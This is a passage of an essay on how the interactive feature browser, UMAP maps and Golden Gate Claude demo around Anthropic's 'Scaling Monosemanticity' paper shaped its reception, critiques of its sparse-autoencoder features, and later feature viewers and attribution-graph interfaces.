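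## Did the interfaces shape how the paper was received and what came after?

Anthropic published "Scaling Monosemanticity" on 21 May 2024, the same day as a plain-language post, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. On 23 May it put Golden Gate Claude online. All three gave the public a way to learn about Claude's features, but only the paper included the feature browser and the interactive maps.

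The post shows the highlighted bridge examples and a map of the features near "inner conflict" as illustrations without feature IDs, so people who read only the post saw the kind of display Pearce worked on but couldn't use it to look anything up. In the post, Anthropic also draws a bigger conclusion from the map than it does in the paper, suggesting that the way Claude arranges concepts might explain its skill with analogies and metaphors. This is speculation, because the map shows only which features have similar directions, not how Claude makes analogies.

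People could use Golden Gate Claude without any display of features. They clicked a bridge logo on Claude's website and typed a question. If they asked how to spend $10, the chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic wanted people to see what interpretability research could do, and explained that nobody had told the model to pretend or given it extra training. The demonstration relied on steering, and the paper does not credit Pearce with any part in the steering experiments.

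### What different readers used

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, wrote about both the paper and Golden Gate Claude. On 21 May, Willison quoted a sentence from the paper that lists three features related to sycophancy, with their IDs. The IDs appear in the paper's text, so the quotation is only weak evidence that Willison used the feature browser. Three days later, Willison described asking Golden Gate Claude for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe and getting one that called for a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks". When Anthropic published its next interpretability papers in March 2025, Willison introduced them as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude".

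The Tildes thread is better evidence that people used the maps. skybrian opened them, singled out one neighbourhood and recommended viewing them on a desktop computer, but nobody replied to that comment. The thread's only exchange was about steering. Another member was amazed that turning down the code-error feature could make Claude remove a bug, and skybrian pointed out that the team hadn't tested how well this worked. The maps did start a discussion on LessWrong, where Burget praised the way they combined three SAEs and Bloom questioned UMAP plots in general.

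Citing the paper isn't evidence that a researcher used the browser. For example, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper for the number of live features in Anthropic's largest SAE and adopts its test for dead features, both of which come from the paper's text.

Policymakers probably learned about the paper mostly from summaries. Anthropic's policy team helped write a two-page summary, and Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research condensed the notes they had made for discussing the paper with policymakers and think tanks.

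The press coverage is also hard to connect with the interfaces. Kevin Roose wrote about the paper in *The New York Times*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, Roose called the research good news that could help solve AI's black-box problem and make models easier to control. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't mention the browser or the maps. He found the article reasonably accurate but worried that it overstated the advance.

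### A check that outsiders could start but not finish

Publishing so many features also gave critics something to work with. The LessWrong critic who objected to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" wanted to know whether SAEs find the same important features each time. In an appendix, the team lists features that might matter for safety, including 22 from the 1M SAE. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, the critic looked for a related feature from the 34M SAE in the same list and found one in only 7 of the 22 cases. These four cases show how the comparison worked:

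| Feature in the 1M SAE | Critic's match from the 34M SAE |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons or warfare | Biological weapons, viruses and bioweapons |
| Seeming harmless but being dangerous underneath | People fooling, tricking or deceiving others |
| Phishing or spoofing attacks | None |
| Spying on someone without their knowledge | None |

The critic concluded that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features. If one feature in Claude could solve the whole problem of AI safety, whether an SAE found it might depend on the random numbers used to start training.

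A commenter replied that the list wasn't exhaustive, and was 80% confident that someone with Anthropic's full UMAP browser could find counterparts in the 34M dictionary for at least some of the 1M features. Outsiders, who had maps of only eleven neighbourhoods, couldn't do this without the company's help.

The commenter was right about the list. Templeton and colleagues include only 68 of the 34M SAE's roughly 12 million live features, so finding no match on the list is very weak evidence that none exists. Five of the critic's 15 misses, including the one about spying, come from the category "situational awareness", where the team lists no 34M features. The team may not have looked for any, or may have looked and found none. The matching also depends partly on judgement. The critic found no match for phishing, but the list includes a 34M feature for the contents of scam and spam emails, which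 another reader might have accepted.

The critic agreed that the list might be incomplete but asked how the team had found the features, since some came in matched pairs. Pearce and Cunningham's nearest-neighbour search may explain this, since it would tend to produce such pairs, but the paper doesn't say whether these came from it.

A proper check would mean finding the directions in the 34M SAE closest to each of the 22 features and reading the examples for each. Readers couldn't do this because Anthropic had the directions and they didn't. The critic's concern is still reasonable, and the missing London boroughs are better evidence for it than the tally.

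The critic based another objection on the paper's text alone. For 82% of the 1M features the team sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. The team considered this weak, but the critic thought 0.3 was surprisingly high because simulated random activity didn't reach 0.02. Both descriptions are fair, since a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance but accounts for only 9% of the variance. The team also looked at visualizations of the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and saw almost no resemblance in meaning, which is better evidence than the correlation alone that the features were not just copies of neurons.

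### Was the paper oversold?

By Mowshowitz's account, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wanted Anthropic to show that the method was useful to engineers, and judged it by whether it beat the alternatives in practice. Casper also accused the company of "safety washing", or presenting its results as more important for safety than they were, and suggested that this might be the main motive for the work.

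The steering experiments are more relevant to that objection than the browser and maps, which show what a feature responds to or resembles but not whether it is useful. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same result with a direction built from one or two pairs of examples. This simpler method worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer the model usefully in the other five. But the team had started with cases where features worked, so the comparison could not have found one where only the simpler method did. They concede that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

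Mowshowitz considered Casper's criticism a useful corrective for overexcited people, but thought it held the paper to an unreasonable standard. Anthropic had asked whether the technique worked and what it could do, not whether it was already the best tool for a job. Mowshowitz was confident that the researchers mainly wanted to make AI safer, although he thought Anthropic had often presented its work favorably.

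Mowshowitz had a different worry, that the examples looked cherry-picked. One of the paper's authors assured him that they weren't, and he also accepted the publication of 3,000 random features as evidence that the findings were more robust. Those features are in the browser that Pearce and Chen made, so this is the clearest known case of an interface affecting a commentator's opinion of the paper. The effect was modest, though, as Mowshowitz still thought that, from the outside, there seemed to be some selection. He doesn't describe reading any of the random features, and their publication seems to have reassured him because other people could check them.

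Mowshowitz was most enthusiastic about steering. He imagined sliders that would adjust a chatbot's personality, and game characters whose reactions a designer could control the same way. He also agreed with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that many people thought the results were newer than they were because they didn't know the earlier work.

### Later feature viewers

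OpenAI released its own feature viewer on 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's paper. It covers one SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 and several for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Willison called the viewer the most fun part of the release. The most interesting feature he found with its random-feature button seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. Letting readers open features at random is useful because it shows them features like this one, which would make poor illustrations in a paper.

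OpenAI's viewer offered only 65,536 features, and its examples came from a public text collection instead of OpenAI's training data. Anthropic had also used public text for its examples, but there is little reason to think OpenAI copied the browser. The viewer came out sixteen days after Anthropic's paper, which is a short time to design and build it. Five of the nine people who wrote the OpenAI paper had also worked on Transformer Debugger, an earlier OpenAI tool that Templeton and colleagues cite.

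Gao and colleagues also pointed out that looking at examples can mislead people. They describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A person who saw only those passages might reasonably call it a feature for the word "stop", but that name is too broad because the feature doesn't respond to "stop" in general.

To catch such mistakes, the OpenAI team measured recall, the share of a feature's real activations that an explanation predicts, and precision, the share of the explanation's predictions that are correct. The explanation "stop" has good recall but poor precision. Precision is close to what Anthropic called sensitivity and had trouble measuring. OpenAI's solution was only partial, because its explanations had to be short patterns of tokens. Testing ordinary English descriptions this way would have taken too much computation.

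OpenAI's SAEs also keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. According to Gao and colleagues, this makes a random sample of a feature's activations more consistent in meaning. It therefore leaves fewer weak, puzzling examples for an interface to display, but that doesn't mean the discarded activations were unimportant.

Neuronpedia is a website with public pages about features in many models. According to the site, its programming interface dates from March 2024, two months before Anthropic's paper, so the 2024 browser can't have prompted its creation. People can now search more than 50 million features and other directions on the site, by the meaning of their descriptions or by running a piece of text through a model. A reader can therefore start with a concept or a sentence instead of a feature ID. The site also lets people steer models,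 which Anthropic let the public do for only 24 hours and with a single feature.

Google PAIR, which published Pearce's article on memorization, has also made an explainer about SAEs. It shows readers how to label a feature from examples, then presents 16,384 features on a UMAP plot. This looks a lot like Anthropic's approach, but the resemblance doesn't prove that one came from the other. Coenen and Pearce had written their guide to UMAP at Google in 2019, and Bricken and colleagues had already used UMAP for SAE features in 2023.

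### From feature displays to attribution graphs

The best-documented successor to the 2024 displays is the interface in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *Circuit Tracing* lists Pearce as third author and as one of eight core contributors, a status that only Templeton and Conerly had in the 2024 paper. That status covers the whole 2025 paper, so it doesn't by itself show that Pearce built the interface.

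The 2025 team built a "replacement model" to trace how features affect one another, which the 2024 attribution lists couldn't show. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to replace certain parts of the language model with features that people can interpret more easily. Each feature takes the model's activity at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts.

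When studying a particular prompt, the team adds a correction for the replacement's errors and keeps some of the model's other calculations fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source feature, *w* is the strength of its connection to the target feature, and *A* is the size of the effect. For example, a source with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2, and another with an activation of 10 and a connection of −0.1 contributes −1. If the target has no other inputs, its total is 1, and it activates if that is above its threshold.

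An attribution graph draws each of these effects as an arrow. In the paper's main example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and then to features for outputting "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The team's software prunes the less influential parts, which typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, too many to understand at once. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count the interactive interface among the eight main parts of their method, alongside pruning and validation. The 2024 paper's credits had listed the displays under tools and diagrams.

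The interface lets a researcher follow a path through the graph and return to parts already explored. In the paper's simplified diagrams, a reader can also point to a group of features and see the visualization for each one. The single-feature display remains, but readers now open it from within a larger figure.

A path that is easy to read can still be wrong, because the replacement model may reach the same answer in a different way from the original. The team checked by changing features in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They generally did, with some exceptions. The graphs also leave out why the model moves information from one token to another.

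Ameisen and colleagues published the interface's front-end code for other researchers. Neuronpedia now offers attribution graphs too, including one for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. That suggests the 2025 work spread beyond Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that the 2024 browser influenced Neuronpedia's older feature pages.

Willison was delighted that Anthropic had published its March 2025 papers as web pages with interactive diagrams rather than as PDFs, and asked for "More of this please!" In May 2026, "Scaling Monosemanticity" also became available as a conventional document on the research archive arXiv. Its figures are static images, though the first page points readers to an HTML version. The text still includes instructions to click feature IDs for more examples and a recommendation to explore other neighbourhoods in the interactive interface. The document keeps the credit for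 Pearce's interactive UMAP plot but can't reproduce the plot, so anyone who wants to use it depends on Anthropic keeping the web version online.
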